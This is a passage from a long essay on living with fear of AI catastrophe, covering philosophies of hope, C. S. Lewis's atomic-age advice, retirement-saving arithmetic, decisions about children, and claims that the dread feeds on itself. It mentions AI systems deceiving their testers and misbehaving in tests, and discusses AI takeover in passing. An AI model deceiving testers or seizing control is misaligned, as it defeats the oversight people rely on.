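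Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people usually accept their chances as they are and judge them good enough to try, rather than acting as if they were better. Her main example, which Rioux recounts in *Hope*, is of two patients with terminal cancer, Alan and Bess. Both have joined an early trial of a drug that they know has less than a 1% chance of curing them, and both want equally to live. Bess's hope of being the exception is "what keeps her going", while Alan dwells on how slim the chance is. On Martin's account, Bess, unlike Alan, thinks the odds permit her to plan around a cure, imagine it and look forward to it, and she treats her desire for it as a good reason to do so.

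Martin thinks neither patient is making a mistake. Bess may need a large hope to hold the rest of her life together, while Alan may need his energy to prepare for death. The same is true of two researchers who put their chance of survival at 5%, which is at least five times the patients' chance. One might work on alignment and enjoy imagining her old age while the other cuts her hours to see more of her parents, and neither would have misread the odds. Of the accounts here, Martin's fits Ladish best, because it gives him a reason to daydream about the future without requiring him to pretend that it is likely.

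Not every hope involves so much judgement. People sometimes hope to get back together with an abusive former partner while thinking that they shouldn't. Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, accounts for such cases by making the third ingredient of hope a matter of attention. Two prisoners, Andy and Red, want equally to escape and agree that the odds are a million to one. Andy tends to think of escape as very unlikely but possible, while Red tends to think of it as possible but very unlikely. When Red thinks about escaping, the improbability stands out more and "swamps" the possibility. Similarly, the hopeful researcher focuses on the one-in-twenty chance of survival, while her despairing colleague focuses on how unlikely it is.

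On Chignell's account, people can change what they are disposed to hope for by repeatedly directing their attention, over which they have some control. They cannot choose what to believe about the odds, and they can hardly choose whether to want their children to live. The account also explains when hope becomes foolish. An all-consuming hope of winning the lottery leads people to neglect likelier outcomes and ends in poverty. A beginner who fervently hopes to get down an expert ski slope may end up paralysed. A researcher who puts the chance of survival at 5% can focus on survival throughout her working hours. If she focuses on it the rest of the time too, she may fail to prepare for the likelier catastrophe, for instance by putting off seeing people she loves until the danger has passed.

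Some philosophers think the odds limit how much a person should hope. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale argue that Bess hopes for the right thing but too strongly, because a chance below 1% is not encouraging. Rioux doubts that this helps answer the practical question of whether the hope does Bess good. Palmqvist considers one in a million too remote to count as a live possibility and changes the prisoners' odds to one in twenty, the same as the researcher's 5%. Chignell sees no reason for such a threshold, since people hope for less likely things. The researcher doesn't have to settle this, but someone who puts the chance of survival at one in a million might.

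### Radical hope

All these accounts assume that people can say what they are hoping for. Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about people who could not. In the 1880s the Crow, a Native American people led by Plenty Coups, had to move to a reservation, where their traditional way of life became impossible. In Lear's view, they lost not just their land and livelihood but also their understanding of how to live well, because their old standards no longer applied to anything they could do. Lear thinks Plenty Coups and his people still hoped that "something good will emerge" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), though they did not yet have words to describe it.

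Radical hope doesn't depend on the researcher's 5%, because it is hard to put a probability on an outcome that one can't describe. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to discover a new way of living well. Lear's idea applies better to a takeover that leaves people alive without control of their future, since their descendants might find lives worth living in conditions that the researcher would now consider ruinous. Less obviously, it also applies if humanity survives by building superintelligence safely. Machines may then do almost everything that people now do for a living, and her idea of a useful life could become as inapplicable as the Crow's ideas did, so her hope for survival is partly a hope for something she can't picture.

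However, radical hope gives her little guidance about what to do this year. The Crow were responding to a loss that had already happened, but she might help prevent the one she faces. Someone who became too comfortable with the idea that good lives might emerge under AI control would have less reason to try to prevent it.

### Hopeful pessimism

Mara van der Lugt, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, would keep the bleak forecast and look for hope elsewhere. In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), she argues against fatalism. Pessimists, in her view, expect things to go badly but do not regard the outcome as fixed, so they can still act. She has climate activists in mind, especially Greta Thunberg, who told an audience at Davos that she didn't want their hope.

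Van der Lugt explains her idea with two paintings by George Frederic Watts, both called *Hope*, one tinted green (1885) and the other blue (1886). Both appear to show scenes of despair. Rochelle (2025) explains the distinction in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*. "Green hope" includes some confidence that things will turn out well, so it fails or turns into denial when the odds are bad. "Blue hope" rests on a sense of justice or duty, the feeling that something has to be done whatever the outcome. Van der Lugt's most striking example is the 1943 Jewish uprising in the Warsaw ghetto. The fighters had almost no chance of winning, but she argues that they were right to fight "for reasons of justice, dignity, and solidarity, if not victory" (quoted in New Humanist, *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*).

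For the researcher who puts the chance of survival at 5%, the great advantage of blue hope is that she would have the same reason to act if her estimate fell to 0.5%. She would not need Yudkowsky's logarithms to see a point in her work. Van der Lugt also thinks that pessimists last longer as activists, because campaigning that depends on good news is "quick to burn up, quick to burn out". That is an empirical claim, and some of the evidence on whether activism protects people from distress comes from studies of climate anxiety.

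The comparison with climate change has limits. After a climate target fails, preventing any further warming still spares someone, so van der Lugt can speak of a duty that continues past the point of no return. Extinction is all or nothing, although delaying it by a year would give eight billion people another year of life. Van der Lugt also says that, unlike the Crow, "we know what we have to do" about the climate crisis. People who fear AI catastrophe disagree about what to do. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, though both thought the danger was grave. A person may keep going out of a sense of duty and still not know which of the two to follow.

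Critics also question whether this is hope. First Things' *Hope Without God?* admires people who persist despite inevitable loss but says the phrase "hopeful pessimism" invites logical errors. Rochelle objects to treating pessimism as a virtue, because pessimism based on evidence is ordinary reasoning, and expecting the worst regardless of evidence sacrifices the clear sight that van der Lugt values. These objections seem right about the labels, since blue hope is close to what most people would call duty or integrity. But a researcher loses nothing by separating duty from hope, because she can act from duty and also hope, in Martin's or Chignell's sense, that her work succeeds.

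### Does hope distort judgement?

Arthur Schopenhauer called hope a "folly of the heart" because it makes what we wish for seem probable. Political philosophers also worry about wishful thinking, and some add that hope for one outcome can crowd out more useful attitudes. Wishful thinking is a greater concern in AI safety than in most causes, because a researcher who overrates her method may help convince a company that its system is safe.

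Pettit replies that hope involves some make-believe but no self-deception, since people can say openly that they are acting as if the odds were better than they believe. In medicine, some ethicists argue that patients who hope to benefit from early cancer trials must have misunderstood the odds and cannot validly consent. *Troubling Hope*, an article on religious faith among such patients, rejects this inference and argues that researchers should not exclude people for hoping. Bess knows her chance is below 1%. Her hope alone gives her doctors no reason to worry about her judgement, but they would have one if she began to put her chance at 30%.

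This shows that hope doesn't always distort judgement, but it may still do so often. A researcher can guard against this by writing down her estimate and what would change it before she becomes attached to a project, and by asking someone with no stake in the project to judge the results. She should distrust her despair as well. William James asked what proof there was that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". Despair may lead her to abandon a promising method after one bad result, and she will probably think she is being realistic.

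### Does failure hurt more after hope?

Seneca compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him, because both come from a mind anxious about the future. He advised people to give up both and attend to the present. Nietzsche called hope the worst of evils because it prolongs people's torment. Yudkowsky similarly advised people not to focus their emotions on a goal they will probably not reach.

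Extinction would leave nobody to be disappointed, so the pain of dashed hope would mostly come earlier, from each failed experiment or defeated bill. How much these setbacks hurt probably depends more on what a person expected than on what she hoped for. Someone who puts survival at 5% expects most of her projects to fail, so she can hope for each one without being surprised when it does. The resolve Pettit describes is useful here because it keeps her from reconsidering, after each piece of bad news, whether to go on.

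Gabriel Marcel, a Christian philosopher, thought it was dangerous to tie hope to a single result. A sick man who hopes to be well by a certain date may despair when the date passes, but he is less likely to if he can also see that "everything is not necessarily lost if there is no cure". Marcel believed this because he had faith in God. A researcher without that faith would need something else in her life that she values whether or not humanity survives.

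One of Ladish's commenters preferred dignity for a more practical reason. If humanity's best chance comes late and unexpectedly, the people able to use it will need to stay calm, and those who have avoided thinking about death may panic for the first time at that moment. Ladish's example of the card player partly addresses this worry, since she has known all along that she will probably lose and is still watching for the card she needs.

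## Accepting the prospect and living an ordinary life

Yudkowsky and Ladish both tell people how to improve the odds. An older answer, which doesn't depend on changing the odds, is that people can still live a good life today, whatever AI does later. In December 2022, Clara Collier read a C. S. Lewis passage expressing this view at the Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering in the Bay Area. Scammell and DivineMango (2023) print a shortened version at the end of a list of ways to face AI risk in the second edition of *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. They mark most of their cuts, but not the omission of "praying", which Lewis, a Christian, had put first among the things people should be doing when an atomic bomb fell.

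### Death was always certain

In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), Lewis told his readers to live as they would have in sixteenth-century London, where plague came almost every year, or on a coast that Vikings might raid any night. He argued that they and everyone they loved had always been certain to die, many of them unpleasantly, and that scientists had merely added one more way to die early. He wanted people to pull themselves together and, if the bomb came, to be bathing the children or playing darts, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

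Whether the new threat adds little to the old ones depends on a person's age and how likely they think catastrophe is. A healthy 35-year-old in a rich country has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in a given year. A 10% risk of extinction over a decade, or about 1% a year, would be about ten times that. For someone in their late eighties, whose yearly chance of dying is nearer one in ten, another 1% adds little. Lewis's reassurance therefore works well for old people, but it works for young people only if they think catastrophe is quite unlikely.

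Lewis expected a different objection, that the bomb might end civilisation as well as individual lives. He replied that civilisation would end even without bombs, because the Earth will become uninhabitable and the stars will run down. He granted that nobody on a ship certain to sink would be indifferent to news that the boiler might blow up now. But he thought passengers who had always known the ship would sink would be less desperate than those who had vaguely imagined they would arrive somewhere.

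This argument would apply equally to a woman of 30 with a fatal illness. A doctor could truthfully tell her that she would have died eventually, but that wouldn't help her. A LessWrong commenter on the essay pointed out that humanity might end thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would, which seems a considerable difference. People have good reason to care about preventing an early end, even if humanity would end eventually.

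Universal death also differs in kind from one's own. The person dying loses one life either way, but extinction also leaves no survivors and prevents anyone from being born later. Philosophers disagree about how much of what people do now would keep its value without future generations. But much of what Lewis lists doesn't seem to depend on them, so his advice holds up better than his reasons for it. A child can enjoy a bath tonight, for example, even if there will never be grandchildren.

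Lewis would not have been satisfied with that. In the second half of the essay, which his secular admirers usually leave out, he argues that ordinary life cannot support itself if nature is all there is. People might then pursue pleasure, but they could not seriously love someone while remembering that the person's beauty was an accident of colliding atoms. Or they might defy the universe and live by human values, which he thought much better but still bound to fail, because those values would come from the same meaningless universe. He concluded that people must be spirits from somewhere else. Most readers without his faith will reject the idea that a value's origin determines its worth, since someone who knows how a violin produces sound can still love the music.

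### Versions for people worried about AI

Duncan Sabien (2023), in *A Way To Be Okay*, starts from a theory he finds fairly compelling, that people are all right only as long as they have some plan and expect it to succeed. A plan that requires being alive in thirty years has become unreliable, so people who have one get depressed, search for another plan or stop looking at the evidence.

Sabien's remedy is to choose a plan that can't fail for reasons outside one's control. He used to tell middle-school students not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head, for instance by refusing to feel settled until their parents admitted to being unfair, because the parents might never admit it. Similarly, a person who can't feel all right unless humanity survives depends on what AI companies do. They can instead define victory as having done the best they could with what they had.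 Sabien thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. He says this "can't quite cut at the core" of him if he has done his best, though he doesn't pretend the loss would be small.

Sabien's view covers people whom Yudkowsky's scale leaves out. A cellist who can't affect the odds of catastrophe can still do her best, and Sabien gives a reason to think that is worth something. He uses the example of the American occupation of Afghanistan, which ended with the Taliban back in power and which critics said had achieved nothing. Without judging whether the occupation was worth it, Sabien replies that girls went to school for nearly twenty years, and that those years happened. Unlike Lewis's argument, his doesn't require the end to be unimportant. If good years count even though they end, then losing the later ones is a real loss.

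The method would probably not work for an anxious perfectionist, who can always think of another hour she might have worked. Sabien anticipates this problem by calling an effort she could not have made a "fabricated option", and he writes that she has lost nothing by failing to take it. But she needs to believe this about her own limits, and she finds that difficult. He also warns that many people need the opposite lesson, because they blame circumstances for what they could have changed.

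It may also fail for someone whose whole purpose was one particular outcome. After an exchange with a commenter, Logan Strohl, Sabien conceded in a postscript that he had probably been wrong on a related point, and that people should be ready to become what Kierkegaard called knights of infinite resignation. Such a knight accepts that he can't have what he loves most, but continues to love it. Sabien himself takes a slightly different approach, which is to look for another way to serve the value behind the thing he can't have. For example, a man who wanted to found a school that would last for centuries might instead teach the children on his street.

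*Another Way to Be Okay* (Gretta Duleba, 2023), written alongside Sabien's essay, begins with grief. Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sex problems for a living, has three children, and she can barely breathe when she thinks directly about their lives being cut short, as they might be. Her first piece of advice is to separate what one can control from what one can't, which includes most of any catastrophe. People who refuse to accept this tend to become anxious, furious or depressed.

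She then describes how to grieve for a future. She pictures the future she had expected in detail, including what she loved about it, and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Then she pictures the world she now expects and notices the differences, a few of which may be a relief. Anger and fear build up and subside. Afterwards she drinks some water, rests and gets on with her life, repeating the exercise when she needs to. She also gives readers permission to work on something unrelated to the catastrophe. She recommends "More Grasshopper, Less Ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper plays. She thinks people should mix work and play from now on, instead of doing all the work first and expecting the reward decades later.

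One reader replied that he agreed with much of this and was still not okay. He envied his wife, who had no idea that people held such beliefs, and thought he should leave the forum for good. Duleba wished him well and hoped he could find someone to talk to who already knew. Her method is to look closely at the loss and then set it aside, but he could not set it aside. Leaving may have been better advice for him. Another reader thought the grief was unnecessary because one can accept a thing in a single step and move on, which may be true for him.

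Nate Soares observes that many people have a "grim-o-meter", which they dutifully keep in line with the state of the world. This can work for a detective looking for a kidnapped child, because a single case can get better or worse, but the world is too big for it. Anyone who matched their mood to all the world's suffering and danger would be at maximum grimness for life, and anyone who matched it to the news would have mood swings over events unrelated to their day. Soares advises setting the meter by what is in front of you. He gets grim when the work gets hard and relaxes when there is room to, so he can look at something terrible, feel his resolve harden and then enjoy a picnic.

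On Soares's account, a person's mood isn't meant to measure how likely they think catastrophe is, so calm people may still believe what they say. Thinking locally helps least when a person's work is about the catastrophe itself. A safety researcher who spends all day reading transcripts of AI systems deceiving their testers gets no relief from it. Some people also can't change their mood by deciding to, even when they have a good argument for doing so. Scammell and DivineMango include several writers who think sadness and dread are reasonable responses to a terrible prospect. Fear can also be informative, so someone who has learned to feel fine regardless should find another way to notice when the danger has changed.

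### Whether to save for retirement

Soares stopped saving. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Business Insider feature by Rob Price, describes several other AI workers who have stopped saving for old age or plan to spend their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said he has less money each year. A researcher given the pseudonym Henry saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He gave a third of his income to AI safety charities and had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work. He was also planning a shelter against engineered diseases, with three years' food, for under $10,000.

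In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks catastrophe is very likely, advises nearly everyone to keep saving. He argues that normal life is worth living even when the probability of catastrophe is high, partly because the normal future may arrive after all. He says that people who aren't ready for that future will worry now about being unprepared, and so will those who love them. They will also find it hard to admit they were wrong once they have a lot to lose by doing so.

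Arithmetic can show how far he is right. Suppose a 37-year-old woman is deciding whether to save $1,000 until she is 67, at a return of 4% a year after inflation. If no catastrophe occurs, she will have $3,243. A risk of catastrophe acts like an extra *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which people mark down money they will receive later. If the yearly risk is constant and *S* is the chance of going *T* years without a catastrophe, the extra rate is −ln(*S*) / *T*. A 20% chance of catastrophe over 30 years gives −ln(0.8) / 30, or about 0.7% a year, and an 80% chance gives about 5.4%.

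| Chance of catastrophe over 30 years | Extra discount rate | Average value of the $1,000 at 67 | How much good a dollar at 67 must do, compared with one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $3,243 | 0.3 times |
| 20% | 0.7% | $2,595 | 0.4 times |
| 50% | 2.3% | $1,622 | 0.6 times |
| 80% | 5.4% | $649 | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 10% | $162 | 6.2 times |

The average includes the catastrophe, in which her savings are worth nothing, and the last column gives the point at which saving and spending come out equal. At 20%, the risk costs her less than a slightly disappointing stock market would. At 80%, she should expect, on average, to get back less than she put in. Even then, it makes sense for her to save enough to stay out of poverty, though probably not much more, because a dollar that keeps a poor woman's heating on at 70 may easily do one and a half times as much good as a dollar spent on a nicer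 holiday at 40. A column in TribLive says extinction is not a possibility "that should dictate anyone's retirement strategy". That is about right for most people, but not for someone who thinks catastrophe is as likely as the bottom row assumes.

The timing of the risk matters as well as its size. Suppose she still puts the total at 80% but expects most of it soon, with a 75% chance of catastrophe in the next five years and, if she survives those, a 20% chance over the following twenty-five. She is as likely to reach 67 as before, so the average value of her $1,000 is the same, but she now has a good reason to wait. If she waits five years, she will need to put in $1,217 to end up with the same amount, and she will only have to pay it if she is still alive. With a constant risk, she has a 76% chance of being alive then, so waiting costs her $930 on average, only $70 less than paying now.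 With the early risk, that chance is 25%, and waiting costs her $304 on average.

If her forecast is wrong, the delay will leave her with less money. Someone who saves $10,000 a year for 30 years at 4% ends up with about $561,000. Skipping the first five years leaves her with $416,000, and to catch up she would have to save $13,500 a year for the other twenty-five. Skipping ten, as Soares has, leaves $298,000, a little over half. A well-paid engineer can afford to make up for a five-year pause, but it is a serious mistake for a nurse, who may never have the extra $3,500 a year. Giving up an employer's matching contributions makes the loss larger.

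Two considerations outside the calculation favour saving. Mowshowitz points out that an American who needs the money early can empty a retirement account in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax. Savers may also do very well in some futures where humanity survives. A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* imagines $1,000 growing to $1 million by 2040, when there may be much better things to buy, though he admits that money might be worthless by then. If AI took over but left people alive, having saved might or might not help them.

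In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both people who replied were against stopping. One had become more careful with money because he expected strange times. He added that even a person who puts the chance of dying within two years at 80% should prepare for surviving, because if they did survive, they would have decades left to live.

Outside the field, people who save less because of AI often worry about jobs rather than catastrophe. *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) is about parents with this worry. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) used a survey of American households and found that workers worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely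 to expect to save a smaller share of their income. In theory, they should save more, because someone who may lose their wages needs a bigger reserve. The economists suggest that many of these workers may already have been short of money. A person who fears both unemployment and extinction has one reason to save more and another to save less, and should work out which fear is stronger before changing how much they save.

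### Debt and study

Few people who expect a catastrophe could gain much by borrowing money on the assumption that it will cancel their debts. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people with a high p(doom) to back it financially, and *You Can't Really Bet on Doom* complains that they treat reluctance to do so as a reason to dismiss those people. Suppose someone takes out a loan at 8% annual interest, with nothing to repay for ten years. If she treats a catastrophe as cancelling the debt, she breaks even on average when she puts the chance of one within ten years at 54%. By that estimate, she also has a 46% chance of owing more than twice what she borrowed. Most real loans are worse for her because repayments start the next month.

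Mowshowitz advises against debt, except perhaps a mortgage. He argues that a borrower who intends to repay a loan in 2033 if the world is still there has to start preparing now, and so gains very little from the loan. He adds that people can be far too uncertain to gamble their finances on the date of a catastrophe but still certain enough to raise the alarm.

Studying is more like saving, except that some of the benefit comes immediately. A student who loves anatomy gets something from each term even if she never practises medicine, but one who hates it and is there for the salary depends entirely on the future, and at a high p(doom) she has a real reason to reconsider seven years of training. She should also consider what the qualification will be worth if AI takes over the work without harming anyone. Julia Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, compares present-day parents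 to people training their children as blacksmiths in 1750, with factories on the way. But the factories took a long time to arrive, and a parent who refused to teach the trade that year would have been acting too early. Mowshowitz likewise tells people to keep their jobs for now and stay flexible.

Wise's children still go to school. After the pandemic, she doubted they would be happier at home, even if school turned out to be useless. She has made smaller changes, such as hugging them more and traveling more, even when that means they miss lessons.

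### Whether to have children

In September 2026, Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's elementary school when she read on her phone that people who build AI thought it could cause human extinction, and she stopped abruptly (Shammas, 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*). Kinder already had children, but people without children have to decide whether having a child would be fair to that child.

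Wise thinks that even five or ten years of life would be well worth having for a child, since she suggests most children are having a pretty good time by the age of one. When she and her husband asked their older children, the children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Mowshowitz agrees, and would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all".

This is a good answer to the worry about unfairness if the worst outcome is an early and fairly quick death. Wise says so herself, and admits that she hasn't thought through the possibility of dystopia or torture. The argument also doesn't show that anyone ought to have children, because a child who is never conceived misses nothing. The case for having a child has to rest on the parents' own reasons, and these depend on the odds. At a risk of 1% a year, a baby born now has an 83% chance of reaching eighteen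 before any catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the chance would be 15%. Jeff Kaufman, in *Personal AI Planning*, suggests asking how much of the wish for a child is a wish for things that come late, such as seeing the child grow up or having grandchildren. Someone who mainly wants those things has more reason to hesitate than someone who mainly wants to spend time with a young child.

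Having children also takes time away from work, including work on AI safety. Wise accepts both having children and not having them as valid choices, but thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. Mowshowitz would make an exception for a very small number of people uniquely placed to help, but tells his reader that "yours is not one of them".

A wrong forecast does more harm when deciding whether to have children than when deciding how much to save, because later effort can't make up for lost fertility. A woman of 38 who waits five years to see what AI does may find that she can no longer conceive. Having a child is just as irreversible, but parents who have one because they expect to survive, and are right, have lost nothing.

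Wise says little about what to tell children, and Mowshowitz would neither hide the danger nor dwell on it. After learning about the dinosaurs, one of Wise's daughters used to check the window for asteroids.

### Whether acceptance is complacency

Soares amends Lewis's passage, replacing tennis with lobbying, because he objects that the essay makes passivity sound sensible. Wise keeps the passage because it helps her, but thinks it undervalues trying hard to prevent the disaster. Lewis could reply that he wanted people to be calm, not idle. He also claimed, without giving evidence, that nothing was more likely to destroy a species than "a determination to survive at all costs", and that people who cared for something more than civilisation were the most likely to save it.

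Soares shows that accepting that one may die is compatible with working to prevent it. The difficulty with Duleba's sorting is that almost everyone can truthfully say that AI is outside their control, and if everyone therefore puts it out of mind, no government will feel pressure to act. Individual voters don't control elections either, but they still have reason to vote. An ordinary life has room for writing to a representative or attending a public meeting, and someone who does that much and then plays tennis is not being complacent.

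Carrying on as normal is harder to defend for people whose job is building the technology than for Lewis's darts players, who were not making bombs. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more capable, and so making things worse. An engineer in that position can't treat "working", the second item on Lewis's list, as neutral.

### Whether a short future favours pleasure over duty

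Some people in Price's feature concluded that they should live more wildly, and tried hard drugs or threw raucous parties. If only a few years are left, it isn't obvious why anyone should spend them caring for a difficult parent.

Mowshowitz objects that living for pleasure doesn't work even as a way of enjoying oneself. He thinks it is fun for a month, or perhaps a year, and then feels empty, though he allows that people differ. He would still bring forward the trips and experiences a person most wants. His prediction is based on one man's experience and may be wrong for a few committed hedonists.

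A better reply is that a discount rate reduces the value of whatever comes late, no matter who receives it. It applies equally to the woman's own retirement and to a forest she might plant for strangers. It does not reduce the value of what comes soon, and that includes many duties, such as making the difficult parent's lunch today. Expecting a short future is therefore a reason to favour the present over the distant future, but not to favour oneself over other people. If anything, some obligations become more pressing, such as apologising to a brother one had meant to make up with eventually.

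Expecting catastrophe does weaken one motive for behaving well. People often keep promises because they will have to deal with each other again, and that reason disappears if everyone knows they won't. But nobody knows when a catastrophe would happen. Even with the savings example's early risk of 24% a year for five years, a friend she lets down today has a 76% chance of being alive next year and could still hold it against her.

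## The view that the dread itself is the problem

Some people doubt that the dread surrounding AI is mainly about AI. Lewis, by contrast, told his readers to pull themselves together but accepted that the bomb was what frightened them. Valentine, a writer who spent years in the community around LessWrong, thinks the danger may well be real but that much of the terror comes from older pain. Several critics of the AI industry go further, arguing that there is little evidence for the danger or that talk of it serves the interests of the companies that claim to fear it. Much of the comfort these critics offer depends on catastrophe being unlikely, while Valentine could be right either way.

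### How fear might feed on itself

Michael "Valentine" Smith cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. His worst years there were 2015 and 2016, and he mostly left the community in late 2018. He stopped living in terror of AI only after a breakdown that brought him close to suicide. In November 2022 he published *Here's the exit* for anyone living in the same terror.

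Valentine's post compares terror of the apocalypse to an addiction. In his account, an addict has a feeling he can't bear and finds something that distracts him from it without addressing its cause. Thoughts about the end of the world are very good distractions because there is always more to think about and nothing else seems as important. They also keep the body in a state of emergency, which makes the thoughts feel true. When the distraction wears off, the old feeling returns and the person goes back for more. Valentine says he is not denying AI risk. He argues that people whose bodies are braced to fight or flee are misjudging their situation unless their survival depends on the next few minutes.

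One reader objected with the example of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he opens a door with a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second takes nearly 28 hours, so he should start right away, even though a few minutes' delay would make no difference. Someone replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help him, because the task takes patience. Both have a point, since a slow danger can justify dropping everything else but rarely justifies panic.

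Many readers disliked the post because it seemed to tell every frightened person that they were under an illusion and to treat any disagreement as a symptom. Others recognised themselves in it. One said the advice would once have helped them a great deal, and added that they still thought AI might kill everyone.

Valentine tried again, more carefully, in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025). His father used to say that people who can't face their own deaths project the fear onto the world, but Valentine suspects the source may lie earlier. Suppose nobody held a crying infant who was too young to have any idea of a mother or of time. The infant can't store the pain as a memory of something that happened, so it affects how the whole world seems. When the adult later comes across a real problem, they describe it in the most horrifying terms available, because the infant's pain has no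 other way to be expressed. Other people with the same history agree that it is horrifying. That feels a little like being heard, but it comforts nobody, so everyone expresses their distress more strongly and the group's picture of the problem keeps getting darker, without anyone lying.

When questioned, he called the part about infancy only one example of how a group could come to favour frightening ideas whether or not they are true. Commenters suggested more ordinary explanations, such as the pleasure of belonging to an enlightened few, or the excuse that the end of the world gives people to ignore overdue bills and dirty dishes. These seem at least as likely as his explanation, and they don't require guesses about anyone's infancy.

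Whatever the cause, Valentine thinks the fear does damage. He says the community has spent about two decades trying to scare people into action. Scaring people makes sense when a house is on fire, but when it is sinking into quicksand over decades, the fear exhausts everyone and the house keeps sinking. He had also seen frightened people deceive others about the purpose of their projects and decide that the end justified the means, and he admits that his own past isn't spotless. He would rather people worked towards a future they wanted, and compares this to offering a colourful whisk to a toddler who is about to chew a toxic marker, which makes the child more willing to give the marker up.

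### What would count for or against it

A friend of Valentine's compared talk about AI to a *Shepard tone*, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. It consists of several notes an octave apart that rise together, with a new low note fading in as the highest fades out. On this view, each year's warnings sound more urgent than the last, while the catastrophe stays a few years away.

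Valentine argues that good arguments for the danger can't settle whether this is happening, because frightened people would find them compelling in either case. He is partly right, since fear can make people overrate an argument. But fear can't change the result of an experiment, and it doesn't explain why people outside the group agree. One commenter pointed to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023, and to tests in which AI systems had misbehaved. Those are signs of a real problem, even if many of the people worrying about it are also distressed for other reasons.

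Another commenter proposed a way to test Valentine's view now, by looking at where people in AI safety put their attention. The date when powerful AI will arrive matters a lot emotionally and somewhat less for deciding what to do, while research into how neural networks work internally is useful but rather dull. If people talk about dates far more than the practical stakes justify, that supports Valentine, and if they put their effort into the research, that counts against him. The commenter's impression was that he was right about most people in AI safety and wrong about a distinct minority. This was only an impression, though, and people deciding whether to save for old age or have a child have good practical reasons to care about dates.

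A third suggestion was to measure how people feel, using a standard mood questionnaire or a smartwatch that records heart rate. Researchers could check whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger. They could also follow people who take up exercise or meditation to see whether they feel better and whether they stop believing in the danger. The second study would be more revealing, because if people's p(doom) fell as they grew calmer, without their having heard any new argument, that would be good evidence that distress had been sustaining it. If only their mood improved, the belief presumably had another cause. Valentine liked the idea but said he was badly placed to carry it out.

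The same discussion included some evidence against the Shepard tone comparison, which implies that the dread never falls. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, had alarmed many readers. One of its authors said that their forecast had moved about a year later over the previous year, to even odds by the end of 2028, and that it was psychologically "really nice" to see it lengthen. MIRI's message has also become more hopeful since 2022, which would be odd if its staff needed the outlook to keep getting darker.

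Valentine's theory is hard to test, mainly because apparent counterexamples can be made to fit it. One commenter described themselves as grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet expected powerful AI much later. Valentine thought this was only slight evidence against him, since most trauma doesn't make people alcoholics either. That is fair, but if the theory allows for both traumatised people who aren't alarmed and alarmed people who don't feel traumatised, Valentine needs to specify which observations it rules out. He conceded in the post that if nothing of the kind were going on, that might be hard to prove.

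### The date he proposed

Valentine suggested that if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction given in advance to sell a share if its price falls too far, so that the owner doesn't have to decide under pressure.

He soon admitted that the date was a poor choice. A commenter told him that most people with fairly short forecasts expected the decisive period to come between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly surprise them. If someone is 50% confident that catastrophe is coming, and thinks that if it is, there is a 10% chance of it happening before January 2028, then reaching that date alive should lower their confidence to 47%. Their confidence should fall sharply only if they had put that chance at something like 80%, in which case it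 would drop to 17%. Another commenter thought that working as hard as possible now and relaxing in 2028 was exactly backwards if the danger would be greatest in the 2030s.

AI progress has since made the condition unlikely to hold. Things in December 2026 did not feel basically the same as they had in June 2025. By then, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. One person in the 2025 discussion had said that if no AI produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, they would lower their confidence that existing methods would lead to superintelligence from 80% to 70%. Several such papers appeared in 2026. Another had expected language models to stall before 2028, and so far they haven't.

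So at least part of the rise in alarm is a response to real gains in AI's abilities. Valentine never denied that AI was advancing, and he was describing how people talk about the threat. Greater ability also doesn't show that a superintelligence would be lethal, which was always the larger disagreement. But people can no longer use his test as a reason to relax. Those who want to know whether their dread has become detached from the danger would do better to watch how they respond to good news. If a promising safety result or a serious bill in parliament leaves them just as frightened as before, or a little annoyed, Valentine's explanation is worth considering.

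### The critics' reassurance

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, friends and relatives of Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney began asking them whether AI was about to kill everyone. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna present a podcast that makes fun of AI hype. The three replied with a list of things to read and watch, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), which describes a subculture in the industry that believes it is building a "machine god". The list quotes Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, which calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. The book treats doomers and boosters as holding two versions of the same view, because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful.

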